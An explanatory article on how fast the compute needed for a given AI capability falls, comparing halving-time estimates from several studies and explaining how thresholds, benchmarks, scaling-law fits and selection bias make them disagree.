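# How fast the compute needed for a given AI capability falls, and why the estimates disagree

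## What a halving time measures

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, not counting gains from better chips. It comes from better network designs, training procedures and training text, which let a later model match an earlier one with less computation. Researchers usually state its speed as a halving time, the number of months it takes for the required computation to fall by half, or as an annual factor, the number by which the requirement is divided each year. "Algorithmic progress" remains the usual term, although it is slightly inaccurate because most estimates also count better data. The research institute Epoch AI groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together on its page *AI software progress*, and Anson Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls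 the term "probably a bit of a misnomer".

Three figures are cited most often. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a set performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that efficiency improves about 4× a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates efficiency gains of around 3× a year. These figures are similar when expressed as halving times: 8, 6 and 7½ months. But Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that they measure different things, because the first two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one. Byrnes accepts the figure for running costs and disputes both figures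 for training, but the distinction doesn't depend on whether he is right about them.

Newer estimates no longer even appear to agree. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, estimated 1.57× a year from small training experiments, while Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated 60× a year from models released between 2023 and 2025. Some of that gap is noise, and a good deal of it comes from differences in definition.

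### Compute and performance

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In the main stage of training, pre-training, a program runs the model over text cut into word fragments, called tokens, and nudges the parameters so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the usual kinds of language model a short formula comes close:

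C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is bookkeeping. Predicting a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The formula covers one training run. It leaves out failed experiments, and it leaves out whatever a developer spent on a larger model whose outputs went into the training data.

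Performance is harder to define. The measure closest to the training process is loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a test text. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and lower is better for both. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Hans Gundlach, 2026) analyses a public contest in which entrants race to train a small model to a loss of 3.28. That is a perplexity of about 27, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

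Most people care more about whether a model can answer a chemistry question or fix a bug than about its loss, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use "performance" for direct measures such as loss and "capabilities" for the problems a model can solve in the world. Benchmarks can measure either, depending on their content. They add that performance rises continuously, while capabilities may appear abruptly. Halving times measured at a fixed loss and at a fixed benchmark score may therefore differ, even for the same models over the same years.

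### A curve that shifts

Performance improves fairly regularly as training compute increases. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this pattern, and it can be plotted as a curve with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. In a made-up example from Amodei's essay, a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%.

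Algorithmic progress moves this curve to the left. Amodei supposes an innovation that doubles efficiency, so that 40% costs $5 million instead of $10 million and 60% costs $50 million instead of $100 million. The shift can also be read vertically. On this curve, spending ten times as much adds 20 percentage points, so spending twice as much adds about 6, and a developer who still spends $10 million now gets 46% instead of 40%. Pilz and colleagues call the horizontal reading the access effect, because more people can afford a given performance, and the vertical reading the performance effect, because everyone gets better performance for the same money.

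The compute-equivalent gain, g, is how many times more compute an older method would need to match a newer one. If the older method reaches performance f(C) with compute C, the newer one reaches f(gC) with the same C. An innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a gain of 2. Effective compute is g × C, the physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5× a year. If efficiency also improves 3× a year, effective compute grows about 15× a year.

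Nobody observes g directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual estimate as a residual. Analysts take an index of capability that ought to track training compute, divide it by the compute actually used, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Economists estimate productivity growth the same way, as the part of output growth that input growth doesn't explain. The residual includes everything the analyst did not model, such as better data and any changes in how people run the tests.

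The picture also assumes that the old and new curves are parallel, so g is the same at every level of compute. If the gap widens or narrows along the curve, the improvement is scale-dependent, and any quoted gain needs to include its compute level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the evidence for widening gaps as conclusive and the simple residual model as misspecified.

The horizontal reading is also hard to measure because companies seldom use efficiency gains to spend less. Amodei writes that the gains end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models", so at the frontier, often nobody trains a model that matches last year's with less compute, and researchers have to infer how much compute it would have needed. Scher avoids this inference by measuring something narrower, catch-up progress, which is how long it takes after one model reaches a capability with a known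 amount of compute for another to reach it with less. Measuring this requires only release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates.

Catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know that the target is reachable and can train on the outputs of the model that reached it, a technique called distillation. Anson Ho points out that this complicates the idea of effective compute. Suppose the largest model anyone has trained used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation lets a much smaller run match that model (the access effect), but it doesn't help a new 10²⁵ FLOP run reach higher capabilities (the performance effect). Multiplying a catch-up rate by the growth of physical compute, as in the 15× calculation above, would then overstate how fast the frontier moves.

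### Training, running and paying

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. It takes roughly 2N operations per token, regardless of the number of training tokens, D. Halving the parameters and doubling the training tokens therefore leaves training compute, 6ND, unchanged but halves the compute needed for each generated token. Developers can also choose to train a small model for longer than is efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that one to two extra orders of magnitude of training compute can save about one order of magnitude at inference. That trade makes a developer less efficient at training and more efficient at inference, without any new idea.

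Whether training efficiency or inference efficiency matters depends on the question. Training efficiency matters for predicting who will be able to train a dangerous model next year. Tadepalli asks how much research a fixed stock of chips could do if AI systems did the work, so the relevant rate is inference efficiency.

The price of getting a benchmark's questions answered depends on the operations per token and the number of tokens, but also on the cost of chips and the seller's margin. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell 5× to 10× a year. To get their 3× figure, they restricted the sample to open-weight models, which have thin margins because anyone can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

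Training costs also reflect both better algorithms and cheaper computation, so they fall faster than the compute required. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 200×, or 3.8× a year. Better algorithms were halving the required compute every nine months, or 2.5× a year, and the computation that a dollar buys was doubling about every two years, or 1.4× a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.6× a year, close to the fall in cost, although the underlying trends cover somewhat different years.

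### Converting the units

If the requirement halves every h months, it halves 12/h times in a year, so the annual factor is 2^(12/h). Turned round:

halving time in months = 12 / log₂(annual factor)

| Annual factor | Halving time | Fall over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 18 months | 3.9× |
| 2.83× | 8 months | 23× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 27× |
| 4× | 6 months | 64× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1,000× |
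| 60× | 2 months | 216,000× |

Halving times make the differences between fast rates look small. The halving times for 10× and 60× a year are only about a month and a half apart, yet after three years the total reductions differ by a factor of 216. Rates of 1.57× and 3× a year have halving times more than ten months apart, but lead to a difference of only a factor of 7 over the same period. Rounding also changes the figures. Ho and colleagues' "eight months" is a central estimate of 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year, which others usually quote as 3×. Their 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to rates from 6.3× down to 1.8× a year.

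Some estimates use other units. Scher works in orders of magnitude, where 1.76 a year means 57×, rounded up to 60×. Tadepalli works in natural logarithms, where 1.17 a year means 3.22×. A gain measured over several years must be converted to an annual rate before it can be compared with other estimates. For example, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7% in seven years. That is a total gain of about 44×, or 1.7× a year.

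### The headline claims side by side

| Source | Claim | Halving time | What it holds fixed | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 2.8× a year | 8 months | Loss on standard test texts | Pre-training compute; better data included, post-training left out |
| Amodei | about 4× a year | 6 months | Score on a task, in the essay's example | Training cost in dollars; more efficient use of hardware included |
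| Gundlach and colleagues | about 3× a year | 7.6 months | Benchmark score | Price of inference on open-weight models, less hardware gains |
| Scher | 60× a year (16× by the median) | 2 months (3 months) | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | Least training compute of any model so far; gains from distillation and post-training included |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× a year | 18 months | Average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks | Pre-training compute of small models, with public methods and public data |

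No two rows match in both of the last two columns. The eight-month figure and the 3× inference figure imply nearly the same rate, but neither confirms the other, because one comes from loss and training operations and the other from benchmark scores and prices. The 1.57× figure also doesn't refute the 60× figure, because the models were trained differently. Patel and Han trained small models from scratch on public text collections and did no post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Scher's models went through those stages and often learned from a stronger model as well.

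Reports often quote these figures without distinguishing what they measure. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a single range of 3× to 60× a year for the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Its concern is whether a legal threshold set in FLOP will keep catching dangerous models, which is a question about catch-up. The 3× figure leaves out post-training, so it is a poor lower bound for that purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× for efficiency, which it defines as using less training *or* inference compute for the same performance.

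Tadepalli needed a rate for inference efficiency, found that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude, and knowingly averaged four that measure different things. The inference result of Gundlach and colleagues gets half the weight. The eight-month result, an image-recognition trend and an experimental estimate of the gains that do not depend on scale get a sixth each. The average is about 2.5× a year, a halving time of nine months. It is not fully independent support for the familiar figure, because two of its four inputs are the eight-month and 3× figures themselves.

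## Choosing the performance level to hold fixed

To estimate how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls, researchers have to choose a measure, such as accuracy on a set of photographs, and a level on that measure, called the threshold. This choice can change the estimated rate several times over, even when the models stay the same.

### Two methods, several halving times

Suppose an old method needs e⁻⁴ units of compute to reach an error rate e, and a new method, published four years later, needs e⁻³. The new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of e⁻⁴/e⁻³, or 1/e, so the gain is larger at lower error rates.

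| Error held fixed | Old method | New method | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 2× | 48 months |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10× | 14.4 months |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100× | 7.2 months |

An analyst who picked the performance level in the first row would report slow progress, and one who picked the level in the third would report fast progress. Neither would be wrong, because the size of the improvement depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports scale-dependent gains between language-model designs.

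### From AlexNet to a fitted formula

In deep learning, this kind of measurement began with image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier, as their threshold. This was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, the share of test images for which the right label was among the model's five best guesses. They retrained AlexNet and more than a dozen later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that threshold. AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. It therefore needed 44 times less compute, with a factor of about 22 coming from fewer passes and a factor of 2 from fewer operations per image. They estimated that the compute needed had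 halved every 16 months over the seven years.

Small decisions near the threshold changed this result considerably. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×. The later designs also reached AlexNet's level early in training runs tuned for the final result. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule, the measured efficiency often rose 2× to 4×, while final accuracy hardly changed.

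The threshold also affects which designs count as progress. VGG-11, another image classifier, used nearly 40% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so it didn't count as progress at this threshold. But it went on to reach 86.8% accuracy, which AlexNet never did.

Hernandez and Brown worried about this and repeated the calculation at 92.9%, the accuracy of a stronger classifier called ResNet-50. They found that the compute needed fell 10× in four years, with a halving time of 17 months, and were surprised at how close this was to the first figure. Changing the task made a bigger difference. In English-to-French translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61× in three years, a halving time of six months.

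Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did without a single threshold. They gathered published results for more than a hundred ImageNet models and fitted one formula to all of them. In it, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped functions, one of effective compute and one of effective data. The effective compute term is

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)

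A year of better algorithms adds 0.159 to C, the same as multiplying compute by about 2.8. Refitting the formula to resampled data gave a slightly slower average of 2.5× a year, or a halving time of 8.95 months (95% interval: 3.55 to 25.4 months). The yearly gain in data efficiency was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Sixteen months lies inside that interval, as Epoch AI points out in its summary of the work, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their estimate shows faster progress. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target by later standards. Early designs can reach an easy target with a modest increase in compute, which makes better algorithms look less important, but they might need an almost arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a hard one.

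Their other reason is that retraining an old design with current software gives it advantages its inventors lacked. Hernandez and Brown concede a similar point, since they believed their version of AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original. The argument is weaker for the faster chip libraries that Erdil and Besiroglu also mention, because both studies count operations, and those libraries speed up each operation without reducing the number needed.

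### How much the threshold matters in real data

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated the halving time at five thresholds of top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first guess is right. The annual factors below are converted from their halving times.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
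| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

They describe this as a spread of about a factor of ten between easy and hard thresholds, but almost all of it comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time shortens by less than a third. The best models without extra training data were then at about 87%, so 88% was at the edge of what anyone had achieved. The figure of 250,000× a year therefore seems to reflect a failure of the method more than the pace of research.

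The first row also counts against their own explanation. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%, and at that level the table implies roughly 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16. So an easy threshold can't be the main reason for the gap. The difference in method (one estimate uses retrained models, the other published results) probably matters more.

Harder levels don't always give faster rates either. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) applied the same approach to programs that learn to play Atari games, counting frames of play instead of operations. The frames needed to match DQN, a 2015 program, halved every 11 months, while those needed to match C51, a later and stronger program, halved every 18 months. Harder levels are usually reached later, so their trends start later and can miss an early burst of improvement.

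For language models, Ho and colleagues used fixed thresholds to check their main estimate. They compared the compute of models with about the same loss as each of three well-known models, and got halving times of 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. The difficulty of the target can hardly explain the 2.5-fold difference between Megatron-LM and GPT-2, because their loss ranges overlap (2.87 to 3.06 and 2.79 to 2.93). Chance is a likelier explanation, since there were so few comparable models at each level. This scarcity of data is one reason Ho and colleagues preferred a formula fitted to all the models at once.

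### Perplexity or benchmark scores

The main advantage of perplexity is that researchers have reported it on the same texts for many years. Ho and colleagues therefore used three old text collections, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank, which gave them about 231 usable models spanning eight orders of magnitude in training compute.

But perplexity on a fixed text is sensitive to how closely the training text resembles it. In one experiment they cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, while keeping the total amount of data the same, cut its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, so this change in training data had the same effect as nearly four years of progress.

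Perplexity also depends on details of the test. Switching from whole words to word fragments can cut it by about 30% in an otherwise unchanged model, and cleaning the test text can cut it by about 10%. Ho and colleagues reply that most of these effects are noise or happened only once, and that allowing for vocabulary size changes the estimated halving time only from 8.4 months to 8.0. Their reply is reassuring about a trend over a decade, but less so about a comparison of two particular models.

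Benchmarks offer less continuity because they stop being useful once systems score near the top. Hernandez and Brown noted that systems took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 7 years on ImageNet and 9 months on GLUE, a set of language tasks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) follows language models from 2018 to 2026 and has to switch from GLUE to its successor SuperGLUE and then to SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, so no single score covers the whole period.

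Near the lowest and highest attainable scores, even a large difference in ability barely changes the score, so a threshold should also lie somewhere in the middle. Guessing earns 25% on four-option questions, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The fitted curve can account for this flattening at both ends. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this by fitting S-shaped curves to the best scores attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute.

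Another remedy is to join many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because most models appear on several benchmarks, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test. An analyst can then fix a value of C as the threshold. The price is the assumption that one number describes a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, so the compute needed for "the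 same capability" depends partly on which benchmarks went into the scale.

Contamination is a further problem, because a model can score well from memory if test questions, or close paraphrases of them, get into its training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked all 1,535 of its training tasks against 3,251 test items for this reason. Without such a check, a newer model that was trained on the answers reaches the threshold with less compute than an older one that wasn't, and the analyst counts the difference as algorithmic progress.

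Developers can also train models on the type of question a benchmark asks, without using the benchmark's own questions. This is legitimate, but it affects a trend in much the same way as training on the questions themselves. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 56 models that had not been instruction-tuned. At equal pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After every model received the same extra training on similar questions, both leads shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

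Memorised answers probably don't explain this. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead in the usual format, where a model's answer is the completion it assigns the highest probability, but they did lead when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. An estimate based on a fixed MMLU score could therefore show rapid progress across late 2023, much of which the older models could have matched with a little practice. The result doesn't show that pre-training methods stopped improving, because some of the newer models may have trained for longer than was efficient, which would hide real gains.

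### Thresholds that older models never reached

A comparison is simplest when the older method reached the threshold, which is why Hernandez and Brown start from AlexNet. This leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, because no earlier system had reached that accuracy and nobody knows how much compute one would have needed. They give a similar example from the board game Go, where scaling up DQN to the level of AlphaGo, a program built for the game, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They conclude that 44× may seriously underestimate progress in image recognition over those years, and they suspect that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterwards.

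Including such gains means extending the older method's curve beyond its last data point, so the estimate depends on the formula used for the curve. In the toy example, the old method needs 10,000 units of compute to reach an error of 0.1 if its curve keeps the same shape. If instead its error can never get below 0.05, and it needs (e − 0.05)⁻⁴ units to reach an error of e, then an error of 0.1 takes 160,000 units. The gain from the new method at that error is 10× under the first formula and 160× under the second. At an error of 0.5, the formulas give 16 and 24 units, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. At an error of 0.05, the gain under the second formula is infinite because no amount of compute gets the old method to that level.

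Applying the eight-month estimate for language models to long periods involves this kind of extrapolation. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000×, but Ho and colleagues report no gain even half that large anywhere in their data. They say early researchers were unlikely to have trained models with enough compute to make such a gain visible. That explains why they didn't observe it, but the 22,000× figure remains untested.

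### What to report about a threshold

Other researchers can compare a halving time with their own only if they know the measure, the performance level and the years it covers. They also need the test conditions, which are the text and tokenization for perplexity, or the question format and any prior training for the test for a benchmark. A study should state whether the older models reached the level or their compute was calculated from a formula, and it should give the result at a second level if the data allow. The same applies to studies that trace the least compute used at a given score, or that compare prices within a band of scores. Reported this way, Hernandez and Brown's result is that the compute needed to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet fell by a factor of 44 from 2012 to 2019. Both the older and the newer model reached that accuracy, and the baseline was AlexNet's full 90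 passes through the training data. At 92.9% accuracy, the compute needed fell by a factor of 10 over four years.

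## Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

An analyst can fit a single formula that includes publication date as an input to every model with usable data, instead of tracking one performance level. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers. Ho and colleagues did the same for language models in 2024, and their fit produced the eight-month halving time.

### The data and the formula

Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 models from 226 papers and ran the tests on 25 models themselves. They could use a model only if they knew its perplexity on one of their three test texts, its publication date, its parameter count and its training set size. About 231 models from 2012 to 2023 qualified. A little under half were transformers, the design introduced in 2017 that underlies nearly all current language models. Most of the rest were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one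 token at a time. They left out distilled and compressed models, which they expected to scale differently, and used at most three models per paper in the main fit.

Their starting point was a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, usually called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. The exponents α and β set how quickly those terms shrink. Doubling the data cuts the third term by about 3% if β is 0.04 and by 23% if β is 0.37.

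To add time, Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both grow exponentially with the year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

A model from a later year therefore performs as if it were larger and had trained on more text than it really did. Putting these effective quantities into the scaling law gives

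L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

where α_year = αa and β_year = βb. The fit produces α, β, α_year and β_year, and the growth rates follow by division: a = α_year/α and b = β_year/β. Effective data doubles when e^(bt) = 2, so the doubling times are

T_N = ln 2 × α/α_year and T_D = ln 2 × β/β_year

Training compute is proportional to N × D. The growth rates of the two factors add up, and so do their doublings per year:

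1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_C is the time in which effective compute doubles, which is also the time in which the compute needed for a fixed loss halves.

In the published fit, β is 0.040 and β_year is 0.036 for data, so effective data grows at a rate of 0.9 a year and doubles every 9.2 months. For parameters, α is 0.068 and α_year is only 0.004, so effective parameters take almost 12 years to double. Together these give 1.38 doublings a year, so the compute needed halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months, the median over many resampled versions of the data.

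The fit can't reliably show how much progress came from needing less data and how much from needing fewer parameters, although these estimates imply that nearly all of it came from data. The 95% intervals for α_year and β_year both include zero. When one was high in a resample, the other tended to be low, so only their combined effect is reasonably stable. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from data to parameters.

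### Ninety versions of the fit

Ho and colleagues tried 15 forms of the formula, each with six strengths of a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, for a total of 90 versions. Some forms gave each test text its own constants or exponents. Others allowed progress only in parameters or only in data, or let the exponents change over time. They compared the versions using leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted each version to all models except one, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model.

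They chose a form with separate constants A and B for each test text but one shared rate of progress. Its average squared error was 0.0486. A form with a separate rate for each text had a slightly lower error, 0.0485, but it had more parameters and didn't yield a single rate. Forms with no time trend had errors of at least 0.063, so a model's date helps predict its loss even when its size and training data are known.

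One form that replaced N and D with total compute failed badly, with an error of about 0.72 and halving times of one to five months. Such a formula treats a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens the same as a model with a trillion of each. The models in the sample varied greatly in their ratio of parameters to data, so compute alone predicted their loss poorly.

The preferred form gave the familiar 8.4 months. Ho and colleagues then varied several of their choices:

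| Version | Halving time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit, with irreducible loss set to zero | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Ten best versions pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Irreducible loss estimated from the data | 8.8 months | 4.2 to 18.7 |
| Allowance for similarity between models from the same paper | 8.1 months | 2.9 to 13.8 |
| Repeated passes through the data counted; models with unknown passes dropped | 3.5 months | 1.4 to 20.9 |
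| Repeated passes counted; unknown values set to one pass | 9.1 months | 4.8 to 16.9 |

The central estimates are close together, except for the 3.5 months from a version that dropped about 90 models, so it is unlikely that any one of these choices produced the result. But all the versions use the same kind of data and the same basic assumption about time, and either could introduce an error that they all share.

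The researchers also tested whether the pace changed by fitting one rate before a given year and another after it. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was usually small for the other cut-off years between 2016 and 2020. They separately estimated that the transformer had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2× over older designs (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×), equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

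### Three published intervals

The version that Ho and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has different numbers. The preferred fit now gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the different forms of the formula gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. The abstract still gives about eight months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22. This headline figure therefore now comes from the pooled estimate rather than the preferred fit, so it also reflects uncertainty about the right formula.

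The conference version also repeats the simpler comparison of models with about the same loss. It gives halving times of 11.7 months at the level of Megatron-LM and 16.6 months at the level of ALiBi. Both are longer than any value in the preferred fit's 90% interval, but they fall within the pooled interval. Each comparison used few models, but the results give some reason to doubt the fast end of the range. Ho and colleagues say they are also sceptical of the fastest values.

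Anson Ho's 2026 essay gives the result as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. This matches the range in the conference abstract, since halving every 22 months is about 1.5× a year and halving every 2 months is 64×, but the abstract calls it a 90% interval. According to Epoch AI, the range is wider than the original because the researchers recalculated it with updated data. Over three years, the total gain would be about 3× at the slow end and about 260,000× at the fast end.

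### Nine years of progress and the share due to compute

The total gain of 22,000× that Ho and colleagues calculated for 2014 to 2023 is very sensitive to the halving time. A 22,000× gain in nine years requires a halving time of about 7½ months, whereas a halving time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400×. The ends of the original interval, 14.3 and 4.5 months, give roughly 190× and 17 million×.

Ho and colleagues note that no gain near 22,000× appears in their data. They also warn that their work is not compelling evidence that anyone could apply every modern method to train an extremely small model that matches a much larger one. Part of the calculated gain may also depend more on growth in compute than on the passage of time, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues.

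Over the same period, the physical compute used for training grew about a million-fold. Multiplying that by 22,000 gives a 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute. Measured in doublings, a little under two-thirds of this growth came from physical compute.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much of the improvement between an older and a newer model came from scaling and how much from better algorithms. They changed the formula's inputs one at a time from the older model's values to the newer one's, and averaged how much each change lowered the predicted perplexity over every possible order of the changes. Better algorithms accounted for about 41% of the gain between a recurrent network from 2012 and an improved one from 2016, but about 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. Across such comparisons, scaling accounted for 60% to 95%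 and algorithms for 5% to 40%. Scaling here includes both larger models and more training data, according to Epoch AI's summary.

The shrinking share of progress due to algorithms doesn't imply that algorithmic progress slowed. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown after 2018, and they think the share more likely shrank because spending on compute grew faster than methods improved. But the shares depend on the fitted coefficients, so they will be wrong if the formula attributes some of the effect of scale to time, or the reverse.

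### When models grow as methods improve

Separating time from scale is difficult because models grew larger over the same years in which methods improved. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations. A simplified case with only one variable shows how much it can matter. Suppose that a shortage of parameters never limits performance and that irreducible loss is zero, so only the data term remains. Taking logarithms gives

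ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀)

Suppose also that training sets grow steadily, with ln D rising by g each year. The logarithm of the loss then falls each year by s = βg + β_year. An analyst can measure s and g fairly well, but the quantity of interest is

β_year/β = s/β − g

and this depends heavily on β. In the table below, training sets double every year, and s is set at 0.064 so that a β of 0.04 reproduces the published coefficients for data.

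| β | Yearly gain in data efficiency | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| 0.04 | 2.5× | 9.2 months |
| 0.05 | 1.8× | 14 months |
| 0.06 | 1.4× | 23 months |

Every row fits the overall trend equally well, and all four values of β lie inside the 95% interval that Ho and colleagues report, 0.023 to 0.062. If all models from the same year were trained on the same amount of data, we couldn't tell which row was right. But the amounts vary widely, and the fit estimates β by comparing models of the same age that were trained on more or less data. That comparison is fair only if developers who used more data had, on average, neither better nor worse methods.

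### Selection bias

There are good reasons to doubt that condition. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, for example in small experiments. The formula of Ho and colleagues also implies that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill relaxes this by adding a term, ε, which is positive for a developer whose methods are better than the average for that year and negative for one whose methods are worse:

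ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

The analyst can't observe ε and fits the equation without it. The resulting error takes three steps to derive.

ln D is the sum of a trend over time, which rises by g a year, and a remainder d, which is positive for a model with more data than is usual for its year. Let k be the average change in ε that goes with an increase of 1 in d. In Whitfill's terms, k is the covariance of ln D and ε divided by the variance of d. It is positive if developers with better methods use more data, and negative if they use less.

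Second, compare models of the same age. When d rises by 1, ln L falls by β because of the extra data and by a further βk because of the difference in methods. The analyst attributes the whole fall to data, so the estimate of β, written β̂, is

β̂ = β(1 + k)

Third, the fit must still match the overall trend, s = βg + β_year. If it credits data with too much of that trend, it leaves too little for time:

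β̂_year = s − β̂g = β_year − βgk

Dividing the two estimates, and writing r for the true rate β_year/β, gives

estimated rate = (r + g)/(1 + k) − g

When k is zero, this estimate equals the true rate. A positive k makes it too low, and a negative k makes it too high. Whitfill proves the same result as a theorem, assuming that training sets grow over time, more data helps, progress is positive and k is above −1. For example, if the true β is 0.04, true progress in the table above is 2.5× a year. A k of 0.25 would lead the analyst to use the row for 0.05 and estimate 1.8×, while a k of −0.25 would lead to the row for 0.03 and an estimate of 4.2×.

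Whitfill gives a plausible explanation for either sign of k. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make k positive. But suppose Anthropic's methods are good enough to beat xAI with a modest amount of data. If Anthropic only wants to have the leading model, it has no reason to use more data, and k would be negative.

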